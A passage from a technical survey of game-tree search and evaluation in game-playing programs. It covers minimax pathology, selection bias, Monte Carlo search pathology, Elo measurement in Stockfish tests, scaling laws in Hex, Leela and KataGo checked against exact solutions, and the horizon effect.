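Nau announced a stronger result the same year in *Pathology on Game Trees*. He considered trees in which every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones, and an evaluation whose errors are independent. For almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches m/(m + n), the same as picking at random, as the search gets deeper. Each further ply makes it more likely that all the moves get the same backed-up value, which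 leaves the program no basis for choosing between them. The theorem applies only to searches that stop before the end of the game, since a search that reaches the end makes no mistakes.

This effect is known as game-tree pathology. The trees in the theorem are artificial, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for pathology in a game that people could play. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search methods. The board is a grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally. They alternate until one square is left. If that square holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation counts the remaining ones, which is sensible because more ones make that player more likely to win.

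Nau computed how often a program chooses the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. He then changed only the way of filling the board. In what he called incremental games, each possible move has a value of +1 or −1, chosen at random, and a square gets a 1 if the values on the path leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to be similar in strength. For these games he estimated the figures by simulation, with 3,200 games of each length. With 14 moves left to play, the results were:

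| Search depth in plies | Right move in Pearl's game | Right move in the incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, searching twelve plies ahead reduces a modest advantage over guessing to almost none, even though the evaluation becomes far more accurate toward the end of the game. With three moves left, comparing the two halves directly finds the right one 94.7% of the time. The twelve-ply search evaluates positions just as close to the end, but minimax loses nearly all of that accuracy as it passes the values back up the tree.

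Kaindl pointed out that the same evaluation is much better in the incremental game to begin with, so comparing the two games does not isolate the effect of similarity between neighbouring positions.

### The best-looking move looks too good

Real evaluations are graded, and with graded evaluations the damage takes another form. Suppose White has 30 equally good moves, and the evaluation of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a pawn. Each evaluation is right on average. The highest of the 30 isn't, because the program picks it partly for its error:

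| Equally good moves | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 pawns |
| 10 | 0.77 pawns |
| 30 | 1.02 pawns |
| 100 | 1.25 pawns |

Because of this selection bias, a position with 30 moves looks about a pawn better than it is. If one of those moves is truly 0.3 pawns better than the rest, the program also ranks it first only about one time in ten.

The opponent's choices cancel only part of the bias, even though Black selects for errors in the other direction. In a two-ply search with 30 moves for White, 30 replies to each, and all 900 resulting positions equal, Black's best-looking reply to each move looks about 1.02 pawns too good for Black. White then chooses among 30 values that are nearly all too low and vary much less than the original evaluations did. The best of them is still about 0.6 pawns too low, so White's choice removes only about two fifths of the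 bias. The direction of the bias depends on who chooses last before the leaves, so in this model the same position would look a pawn too good for White at one ply and more than half a pawn too bad at two.

Sadikov and colleagues measured the bias in the chess ending of king and rook against king. The ending has only 28,056 positions with Black to move, counting mirror images once, and a database gives the exact number of moves to mate for each. They added random errors of a known size to these numbers, used the results as evaluations, and backed them up with minimax from depths of up to 32 plies. White always had the last choice, and the backed-up values were always too optimistic. Most of the bias appeared in the first two plies.

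For evaluations with moderate noise, the values backed up by search were at best slightly more accurate than the originals, and sometimes less. But when Sadikov and colleagues corrected for the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth. They also had White play out all 25,233 winning positions against perfect defence and counted the extra moves White took. Deeper search improved play by reducing this number, until it levelled off. White played almost perfectly without any search when the initial error was a quarter of a move, but couldn't force mate within the 50 moves allowed when the error was five moves.

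A case with two equally good moves shows how both findings can be true. If their evaluations have independent errors of half a pawn, the higher one is 0.28 pawns too high on average but varies around that average by only 0.41 pawns. These effects cancel exactly, so its root-mean-square error is still 0.50. But if every move has about the same bias, the smaller variation makes comparisons between moves more reliable.

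The bias does harm when it differs between moves. Suppose one move gives check and leaves Black two replies, while another leaves 30. Under the same assumptions, Black's choice of reply makes the check look 0.28 pawns worse than it is and the other move 1.02 pawns worse, so the bias alone favours the check by about three quarters of a pawn. Exact values cause a similar problem. A draw by repetition is worth exactly zero, so a program that overrates all its uncertain lines by half a pawn will turn down draws it should accept.

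In practice the biases are probably smaller than these figures, because an evaluation that is wrong about one position is usually wrong in the same direction about neighbouring positions. An error shared by all the moves doesn't affect which one is chosen. If half the error variance is common to all 30 moves, the overestimate from selection falls from 1.02 to 0.72 pawns.

### Why chess escapes

Chess programs do get better with deeper search, so at least one assumption behind the theorems must be wrong for chess. In 1982, Beal, Nau, and the team of Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams all questioned the assumption that neighbouring positions are independent. One move usually changes a chess position only slightly. If White is a rook ahead, White is still a rook ahead after most moves, so most of the positions that follow are also won. It is therefore common for several replies to win, and in those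 cases search cuts the error from 10% to 1%. According to Kaindl, Beal checked a complete database for the ending of king and pawn against king and found that neighbouring positions were similar enough for minimax to help.

Pearl agreed that enough similarity removes the pathology but doubted that chess has enough, since a player who tries to can ruin almost any position in one move. Kaindl answered that a full-width search mostly tries stupid moves, and that most of its leaves are therefore so good for one side that one more stupid move wouldn't change the winner. This is plausible, though Kaindl gave no count of such leaves.

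Pearl's own explanation was that ordinary games are full of traps, moves that end the game early. A checkmate reached by the search has an exact value, and the positions just above it get reliable values too. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a 1980s paper that went online much later, reports an experiment that supports this explanation. A program played the same game with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made its play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels.

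But final positions are rare in chess searches. Kaindl cites statistics from the program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, where checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search and seldom reached 1%. Search is useful even when it finds none. Kaindl preferred a broader definition of a trap that includes any forced loss of material, such as the loss of the queen in the example above, and searches find such losses very often.

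In the ending that Sadikov and colleagues studied, neighbouring positions are similar and there are plenty of traps, since White can lose the rook within two moves. The raw errors still didn't shrink with deeper search. Sadikov and colleagues concluded that similar neighbours and traps together are not a sufficient explanation, and that selection bias had kept the earlier models from showing the benefit of minimax.

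In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek found that graded values alone can remove the pathology. His model is the same as Beal's, except that positions have real-number values instead of being wins or losses, and the evaluation adds a random error of the same typical size at every depth. The only similarity it assumes between neighbouring positions is that one move can change the value by only a limited amount. Positions near a balanced one are therefore also close to balanced, and it is easy to misjudge who is winning. Deeper in the tree, many positions are clearly won or lost. With a typical error of half a pawn, an evaluation gets the sign wrong 34% of the time if the true advantage is 0.2 pawns, but only 0.003% of the time if it is 2 pawns. A deeper search therefore makes fewer mistakes about who is winning at its leaves, even though its evaluation is no more precise there.

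The pathology returns if the evaluation has too few grades. Taking maxima and minima discards the highest and lowest values, and after a few plies only two values may be left. This happens sooner when there are more moves per position. Shannon wanted a graded evaluation because fallible players find some wins easier than others. Luštrek's result gives another reason, which is that the grades preserve information minimax would otherwise lose.

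Some people suggested a simpler explanation, that evaluations become more accurate near the end of the game. This is the weakest of the four explanations. Experts Nau consulted disagreed that this happens in chess, where evaluation functions were notoriously bad at endgames. In Pearl's game, evaluations do become much more accurate near the end, but the game is still pathological. According to Kaindl, Pearl's analysis showed that the improvement would have to be very large to make up for the errors that minimax adds.

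### Where the pathology remains

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared the proposed causes of pathology in one large experiment. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) summarises the results. In artificial trees, pathology was more likely and more severe when positions had more moves, the evaluation had fewer possible values and neighbouring positions were less similar. In chess endgame databases, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. Kalah, an African sowing game, was the first real game to show the effect consistently, when positions had enough moves.

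Zuckerman and colleagues argue that local pathology is unavoidable in any game that both players can win. Such a game must contain positions where every move loses, and those are the positions where one ply of search raises a 10% error rate to 19%.

Wilson and colleagues had proposed a remedy, a program that stores an estimated chance of error with every value and uses the static evaluation wherever its estimated error is lower than the search's. In a small example with 10% errors at the leaves, this reduces the chance of misjudging the first position from 17.3% to 9.1%. In 10,000 of Pearl's games with artificial errors, it was the only one of three methods that didn't get worse with depth. But the method requires knowing how often its evaluation is wrong, and it assumes that the errors are independent, which Wilson and colleagues admit is generally false. It also has no equivalent of alpha-beta,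 so it searches less deeply in the same time.

Nau (1983) tried a different rule for backing up values, which treats evaluations as independent chances of winning. If Black has two replies, each with a 60% chance of winning, minimax backs up 60%, while this rule backs up 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The rule does better than minimax in Pearl's game. In chess, the two replies usually win or lose for the same reasons, so 84% would be far too high. The rule also has no suitable pruning method.

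### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Averaging avoids some of the problems of picking a single leaf, but it has its own pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed this with artificial games in which they could set how easily a player can lose a winning position. When the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 every move in a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

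Take γ = 1 and two moves per position, and suppose the program, to move in a won position, can recognise won and lost positions perfectly. The share of positions that are won for the program depends on how far down one looks:

| Plies after the program's move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
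| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 65.6% |

If a search spread its visits evenly and averaged the evaluations, the difference between the moves' averages would halve with every ply, and an unevenly filled last level could change which move it chose. Minimax would choose correctly at any depth here, because the evaluations are perfect.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens with γ = 1 if the constant c in the selection rule is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)). For a search of only 100 positions, that is about 330, compared with the theoretical value of √2, so the theorem hardly applies to real programs. Their experiments are more relevant. They ran searches of 10 to 100,000 positions on 500 games for each combination of settings, using evaluations drawn at random from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations for winning and losing chess positions. With γ = 1, longer searches chose worse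 moves at every value of c they tried. With γ = 0.9, the effect depended on the other settings, and with γ = 0.5, it was almost absent.

To see which case is closer to chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate in real positions. It was above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of them. These estimates are probably too high, because any change in the sign of the evaluation was counted as throwing away a win. A move that takes the position from +0.1 to −0.1 therefore counts as a blunder, even though both positions are almost certainly draws between strong engines. The randomly drawn evaluations also have independent errors, the assumption that had already misled people about minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the effect occurs in real games, and they recommend that anyone who uses the method plot the quality of its decisions against the length of the search.

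*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) includes such a comparison for MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), longer searches improved play. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once searches reached thousands of visits, possibly because errors in the predicted consequences had accumulated. AlphaZero and Leela apply the real rules at every step of the search, so their errors come only from the networks' evaluations and move probabilities, and from where the search stops.

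## Measuring how close play comes to perfect play

Researchers can measure how well a program's search and evaluation work together in two ways. They can have the program play other programs and compute an Elo rating, or they can compare its moves with the true value in positions where someone has computed it.

A program can look much better on the first measure than on the second. People assumed that Marvin and Softwari, the two top programs for the sowing game Awari, were almost perfect. Then Romein and Bal solved the game and found that the programs' moves were correct only 82% and 87% of the time (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*).

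### What an Elo rating can hide

A mistake lowers a program's rating only if an opponent exploits it. If all the programs in a tournament misjudge the same kind of position, their games don't reveal the error. A rating also depends on the opponents, the time limit and the starting positions. And it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, which fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

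In chess the biggest problem is draws. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but it scores only 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390 points.

To reduce draws, testers use openings that give one side a clear advantage, and they play each opening twice with the colours swapped. If the advantage is roughly enough to win, the stronger program can win with the better side and draw with the worse one, winning the pair 1½–½.

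Tests of Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, which the project has published, show how much the openings matter. Each row covers 35,840 pairs of games:

| Openings | Seconds per game | Pairs won by Stockfish 17 | Pairs level | Pairs lost | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary moves | 10 | 53.4% | 44.8% | 1.7% | 108 |
| Three ordinary moves | 60 | 37.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% | 72 |
| One side better | 10 | 80.6% | 18.2% | 1.2% | 165 |
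| One side better | 60 | 84.8% | 14.7% | 0.5% | 164 |

Each side also gets a hundredth of the stated time for every move it plays. From ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 won 31 pairs of games for every pair it lost to Stockfish 14 in the short games, and 103 for every pair it lost in the long ones. Its advantage grew with more time, but the long games also produced more draws, which reduced its measured lead from 108 to 72.

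The developers also use a measure that ignores level pairs:

G = 100 · log₁₀ [(2a + b) / (2c + d)].

Here a and b are the numbers of pairs won 2–0 and 1½–½, and c and d are the numbers lost by the same scores. In the long games, G is 205 with ordinary openings and 221 with unbalanced ones, so it depends much less on the choice of openings than Elo does. The announcement of Stockfish 17.1 reports that the new version gained at most 20 Elo points on its predecessor but won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost.

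Unbalanced openings test how well a program wins good positions and holds bad ones, but some of those positions would rarely arise if both sides were free to choose their first moves.

### What extra thinking time is worth

Stockfish's developers collect measurements of this kind on a wiki page called *Useful data*, which the Chessprogramming wiki credits to Joost VandeVondele. In one of the older tests, Stockfish played 1,000 games against a copy of itself with an eighth of the thinking time. It won 561, drew 434 and lost 5, a difference of about 218 Elo, or 73 points for each doubling of the time.

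A 2023 test gives a similar figure for a program with a neural network. The developers switched off the shortcut that updates NNUE's first layer after each move. The evaluations stayed the same, but the program examined only 0.70 million positions a second instead of 1.29 million. This lowered its rating by 68 Elo, or about 76 Elo per doubling of speed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 test used unbalanced openings, which make Elo differences larger.

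Extra time helps a program less when it already has plenty. Running 1% faster gains Stockfish about 2.1 Elo in 10-second games but only 1.4 in 60-second games.

Some of this decline is probably just an effect of more frequent draws. In another older test, Stockfish running on eight processor threads played a copy running on one. The extra threads gained it 327 Elo in 10-second games and 179 in 60-second games. In the longer games, draws rose from 25% to 52%, but the number of wins per loss also rose, from 107 to 159. The second ratio is very uncertain because it rests on only three losses. Still, there is no sign that the extra threads became less useful in games that weren't drawn.

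Time and the number of positions examined are better measures of effort than the search depth, in plies, that a program reports. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply in a search to depth 50. It skips more than 90% of the moves, so it can miss a short forced mate that a full search to a much smaller depth would find.

Two programs that report the same depth may have examined very different numbers of positions. When the developers set Stockfish to find its two best moves instead of one, it lost 97 Elo at a fixed time limit because it used some of that time on the second move. At a fixed depth of 18 plies, it gained 46 Elo because it examined more positions before reaching that depth.

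### What a better evaluation is worth

The largest single jump in Stockfish's strength came with version 12 in 2020, the first with NNUE. The developers later played a tournament between old versions, in five-second games from unbalanced openings. They set version 7 at zero and also measured what a 20% difference in thinking time was worth to each version:

| Stockfish version | Elo | Value of a 20% difference in time |
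|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 38 |
| 10 | 200 | 38 |
| 11 | 231 | 41 |
| 12 | 406 | 38 |
| 13 | 477 | 28 |
| 14 | 553 | 28 |
| 15 | 628 | 25 |

Version 12 gained 174 points over version 11, which had gained only 32 over version 10. If each further 20% of time had helped version 11 as much as the first 20% did, it would have needed two to three times as much time to match version 12. The real factor is probably higher, because each further increase in time helps less.

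The network very likely accounts for most of the 174-point gain, but not all of it, because the search code also changed between the two releases. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a graph of test results from August 2020, which rose steeply as soon as the developers merged the network. The gain also came even though the network takes longer to compute than the old evaluation. The closest thing to a measurement of evaluation alone is the later gap of about 250 Elo between the two evaluations, after the network had improved.

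### How much search makes up for a weaker program

Elo points are awkward for comparing different kinds of gains, because the meaning of a point depends on the openings used. Testers can avoid them by giving the weaker program more time until the match is even.

The developers did this with Stockfish 14 and 17, again from unbalanced openings. Stockfish 17 always had 10 or 60 seconds, while Stockfish 14 got up to eight times as much:

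| Time for Stockfish 14 | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

In the short games, Stockfish 14 needs a little over six times as much time as its opponent to match it. In the long games, it is still behind with eight times as much. The developers give a factor of 16, which must be an extrapolation. This is reasonable because going from four to eight times the time cut the lead by 42 points, and another doubling would remove almost all of the remaining 46.

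Both versions use neural networks, and the tests don't show how much of Stockfish 17's improvement comes from a better network and how much from better search. Extra time is a poor substitute for that improvement, especially in long games.

Braun's small self-play system from 2026 allows a cleaner comparison, because one network played at five search budgets. The project also trained a much smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many weights, on positions from the same system's self-play:

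| Visits per move | Full network | Gain | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 2,873 |

The returns clearly diminish, though the exact gains are uncertain. Each rating comes from 100 games against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Braun tried two such limits for each search size, and at 100 visits the two matches gave ratings 128 points apart. The largest searches also examined up to 16 positions at once to save time, so the program chose some positions before the results of others were available. This makes a search slightly worse and may explain part of the drop in gains.

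The small network with 100,000 visits is about as strong as the full one with 1,000, so at this level it needs roughly a hundred times as much search. In an earlier experiment with shorter searches, a small network of similar size needed 850 visits to match a larger network's 64, about 13 times as many. The two experiments used different networks, but their results fit the pattern in Stockfish, where a weaker program needs more extra search time to match a stronger one as the searches get longer.

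A small network is also faster. In that earlier experiment, the small network got 186 visits in the time the large one took for 64, but was still 166 Elo behind.

Search made an even larger difference to AlphaGo Zero, which gained 2,130 Elo from searching for five seconds a move. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody can measure that rate directly. The 2,130 figure comes from a tournament that also included programs of intermediate strength, and it relies on Elo's assumption that rating differences add up.

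Even so, the network without search was only 89 Elo points behind AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also compared network designs while keeping the training games and thinking time fixed. A more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

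### Hex, where the scale has a top

None of these ratings shows how far a program is from perfect play. Perfect play can be rated in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave MoHex a rating of zero, so every weaker player has a negative rating.

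Jones trained about 200 networks by the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training and had the versions play each other. With little computing, the best rating that any version reached stayed near the level of random play. With more, it rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computing, then levelled off at zero, where the best programs won half their games against MoHex. Each step up in board size, such as from 5×5 to 6×6, multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

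Under the Elo formula, a rating difference of D gives the stronger player odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, at least in a game without draws such as Hex. A slope of 500 points per factor of ten in computing therefore means that the odds grow as the 1.25th power of the ratio of the players' computing. Twice the computing gives odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that a very simple game gives the same figure. In that game, each player draws random numbers in proportion to his computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as his opponent has two thirds of all the numbers, and so has the highest one two thirds of the time. Jones thinks the match might be a coincidence.

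According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar rules in Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game.

Jones also varied the amount of search during play. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much in each search to reach the same rating, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised him, because training takes far more computing than one search. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that may come up.

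In Hex, Jones's individual networks also stopped improving at some point, many of the smaller ones far below perfect play. When a chess program gains less and less from training or search, one therefore can't tell from its ratings alone whether it is close to perfect play or only to the limit of its own network. Braun's small network was close only to its own limit, since it gained just 176 points from ten times the search while far stronger players existed.

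### Leela against the tablebases

For chess endings, tablebases give a direct measure of how close play comes to perfect. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces. They used every position in which some legal moves changed the result and others didn't, and counted a mistake whenever Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

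They compared two networks from the same training run, a weak one from near the beginning and a strong one from 2021. Each chose moves either by its policy network alone or after a search of 400 visits. Adding up their figures for the six endings with four pieces, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives:

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Chance of 40 moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 10.0% | 1.5% |
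| Weak | 400 visits | 0.83% | 72% |
| Strong | None | 0.23% | 91% |
| Strong | 400 visits | 0.0035% | 99.9% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or one in about 29,000 positions. It made none in endings with three pieces. Training and search each greatly reduced mistakes, and they worked best together. Search removed 11 of every 12 mistakes made by the weak network and 66 of every 67 made by the strong one. A longer search helped further, and with 1,600 visits the strong network found a winning move in every won position with queen against queen or queen against rook.

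The last column isn't from the paper. It assumes that mistakes are independent, although they cluster in difficult positions. But it gives an idea of why even a small error rate per move can matter when a win takes many moves.

The mistakes were most common in unusual positions. With queen against rook, for example, the side with the queen nearly always wins, and only 3.4% of the positions Haque and colleagues tested were draws. The strong network without search was wrong in about 2% of those draws, compared with 0.25% of positions across the whole ending. When they sorted positions by the number of moves to mate, the network also did worse at distances that few positions had. They suspected that such positions had also been rare in training but hadn't yet checked.

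How quickly search corrects a mistake depends on the value network. In one won position, Leela had to choose between three king moves, two that won and one that drew. Its value network rated the drawing move at 0.91 and the higher-rated winning move at 0.85. The search needed about 12,000 visits to switch to a winning move. In another position, the policy network preferred the right move from the start, but a search of up to 1,600 visits led the program to choose a different one. It returned to the right move after about 2,700 visits.

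Error rates like these apply only to the network tested, not to Leela in general. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) repeated part of Haque and colleagues' study with a later version of Leela. Without search, this version was wrong in 0.96% of positions with queen against queen, compared with 0.15% in the earlier study. The two studies probably used different networks.

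Sadmine and colleagues also tested a 1% sample of positions with five pieces. The hardest of these endings was bishop and knight against a pawn, where Leela without search missed the win in 3.4% of the won positions and Stockfish in 4.3%. With a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes. The comparison between the two programs is less useful because Stockfish was limited to a rating of 2850 to make the contest fair, and it is designed to choose some worse moves when its rating is limited.

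Haque's master's thesis (2021), also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, had already covered five-piece endings. According to Husna and Müller's summary of this work, some of these endings are far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

Comparison with the true value also has limits. It covers only the last phase of the game, and it weights all positions equally, although many of them hardly ever arise in play. It also counts any move that keeps the win as correct, even one that makes no progress toward it.

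### An exact test in Go

There are no tablebases for Go, but some specially built endgames split into separate regions that a program can solve one by one before combining the results. Husna and Müller took 22 such problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, along with easier positions derived from them, and compared KataGo's moves with an exact solver's. In the book's problems, White moves first and can win by half a point, but often only one or two moves win.

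| Positions | Strong network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58% | 74% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 94% | 98% |

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, yet these results are far worse than Leela's in the chess endings. The problems are unusually hard because they contain many moves of nearly equal value and leave no margin for error. KataGo also plays to win, and ordinary games provide little reward for learning differences of a fraction of a point.

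The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving, but even with the longest searches it solved only about 60% of the hard problems.

The study also shows how mistakes add up over a game. Husna and Müller had KataGo play against the solver from positions KataGo could win, with 500 visits a move. In the table's second group of positions, KataGo had found a winning move 98% of the time with only 100 visits, but it won 90.8% of the games played from them.

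### What tablebases are worth to Stockfish

A program can also look up the true value during its search. If that hardly improves its results, its own play in those positions must already be good enough for most games. Stockfish's developers tested each version with and without tablebases of up to six pieces, in 10-second games:

| Stockfish version | Elo gained from tablebases |
|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 14.5 to 16.5 |
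| 11 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4. The drop between versions 11 and 12 came when NNUE was introduced, probably because the network evaluates endings much better than the old hand-written rules did.

There are other possible reasons, though. A stronger program more often settles the game before only six pieces are left, when the tables come too late to change the result. Its improved search can also solve more endings without help. Reading the tables takes time, which may cancel part of a small benefit. The gain also rose again from version 12 to version 13, by more than the margin of error, although both versions used NNUE, so something other than the switch to a network affects these figures.

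A better test would have used one version of Stockfish with each of its two evaluations, with and without the tables. That was possible until the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023.

Measuring how much endgame tables improve a program's play takes a very large number of games. Jouni (2021), a user of the programming forum TalkChess, played two matches of 1,000 games from endgame positions and found gains of 5.2 and 5.9 Elo. The margin of error was 12.6 Elo, so the tables could have added nothing, or as much as they added to Stockfish 11.

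A gain of 2.7 Elo is four extra points in 1,000 games. The figure covers only the endings that come up in Stockfish 15's own games, and only mistakes that an equally strong opponent punishes, so it does not show that Stockfish 15 plays all six-piece endings almost perfectly.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how good an evaluation can get if the program doesn't search at all. They trained a network to take a position and a move and predict the winning chance that Stockfish would report after searching. For training data, they took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with up to 270 million weights. To play, it rates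 each legal move once and picks the one with the highest rating.

Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament that included Leela and AlphaZero, with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The largest transformer reached an Elo rating of 2,299. Stockfish reached 2,711 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same time used to produce the training data. The network had therefore learned a great deal from Stockfish but was still 412 points behind. Memorizing the training data can't explain how well it played, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the data.

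Without search, Leela's value network was even stronger than the transformer, but the comparison isn't like for like, because Leela learned from its own games and its input includes earlier positions. The transformer's input is little more than the current position. In each of the older programs, a search of 400 visits added at least 440 points to the rating of the better of its two networks.

The transformer doesn't search during the game, but producing its training data took about 8,864 days of computing by Stockfish. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, much of the computation happens in training instead of during play.

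The paper became known mainly for another figure, a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, the same network was rated 2,299. The gap of almost 600 points illustrates how much a rating depends on the opponents. People miss tactics in fast games, and they tend to resign when they are losing badly, while a program may play on.

That last difference matters because the network had trouble finishing games it was winning. The way Ruoss and colleagues labelled the training data largely explains this. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into winning percentages with Lichess's formula and divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal steps. The top step begins at 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns. It includes all larger advantages and every forced mate, whether the mate takes two moves or twenty. The network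 therefore learns almost nothing about which of two winning moves is faster, and each extra move is another chance to make a real mistake. Its input also doesn't show whether a position has occurred before, so Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate safeguard against draws by repetition.

Leela's developers were working on transformers at the same time. Ruoss and colleagues mention a technical report by Monroe and the Leela team that describes a design called ChessFormer and compares it with the networks Ruoss and colleagues built. Leela combines such networks with a search, which can find the mate that a single evaluation of each move misses.

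## Errors that longer search does not remove

The tests on chess endings showed that search corrects most of the mistakes in an evaluation, but some kinds of error remain. A loss may lie just beyond the depth where the search stops, however deep that is. The evaluation may be wrong about every position the search can reach. The program may also never examine the move that matters, because it has to skip most moves to search deeply.

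### Pushing a loss out of sight

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, analysed the best-known of these errors, the horizon effect. A program that can't avoid a loss plays delaying moves until the loss falls beyond the end of its search, and then evaluates the position as if the loss would not happen.

In his main example, a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn from c5 to c4. White also has a pawn on e4 that can advance and attack a black knight. A program that searches three plies compares these lines:

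| White's first move | The next two plies | Material lost, as the program counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3 | Black's pawn to c4, any white move | A bishop for a pawn, or 2 pawns |
| Pawn to e5 | Black takes the pawn, bishop to b3 | 1 pawn |

The program advances the pawn. Black can still move to c4, but in this line the move would come on the fourth ply. White therefore loses a pawn and then the bishop. On the next move, the program gives up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a large advantage into a hopeless position. A human observer can recognise the error by the pointless sacrifices, each followed by another drop in the program's evaluation.

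Programs usually use a quiescence search to avoid evaluating positions in the middle of an exchange. When the main search reaches its full depth, the side to move may accept the static evaluation or make a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until neither side gains by capturing. With a quiescence search, even a one-ply search would find the recapture in the earlier example where White's queen takes a protected pawn.

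Quiescence search doesn't save the bishop, because Black's move to c4 is not a capture. Some programs of the time therefore searched two plies further along any line that looked like a new best one. The two extra plies are enough to find the move to c4, but not a threat that takes two quiet moves to carry out.

Programs can also extend the search after particular kinds of move. In the forum post *Re*, Hyatt (2006) explains why checks are especially troublesome. If White is about to lose a trapped queen, White can keep giving check, and Black has to answer each time. The checks use up the search depth, so the program scores the queen as safe. Hyatt's remedy was to search one ply deeper for every check.

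Check extensions do not help with delaying moves that aren't checks. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives a position that he used against the programs of the early 1980s. A white bishop attacks Black's rook along a diagonal, and Black wins easily by giving up the rook. Many programs instead blocked the diagonal with a pawn, which the bishop captured. They then did the same with a second, a third and a fourth pawn, by which time the position was a draw.

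People could also cause the error on purpose. In another of Friedel's positions, a computer's knight was stuck in the corner, next to White's king. White would have lost by taking it at once. If White moved the king away instead, the computer sacrificed both of its pawns to delay the knight's capture, and White drew.

Berliner also described the reverse error, in which a program seems to achieve something it can't. Suppose a white knight would stand well on e5, but Black can always drive it away by moving a pawn to d6. In a five-ply search, the program exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 on the last ply. The pawn move that drives it away would come on the sixth ply, which quiescence search doesn't examine because no captures are pending. The program therefore makes exchanges that gain it nothing.

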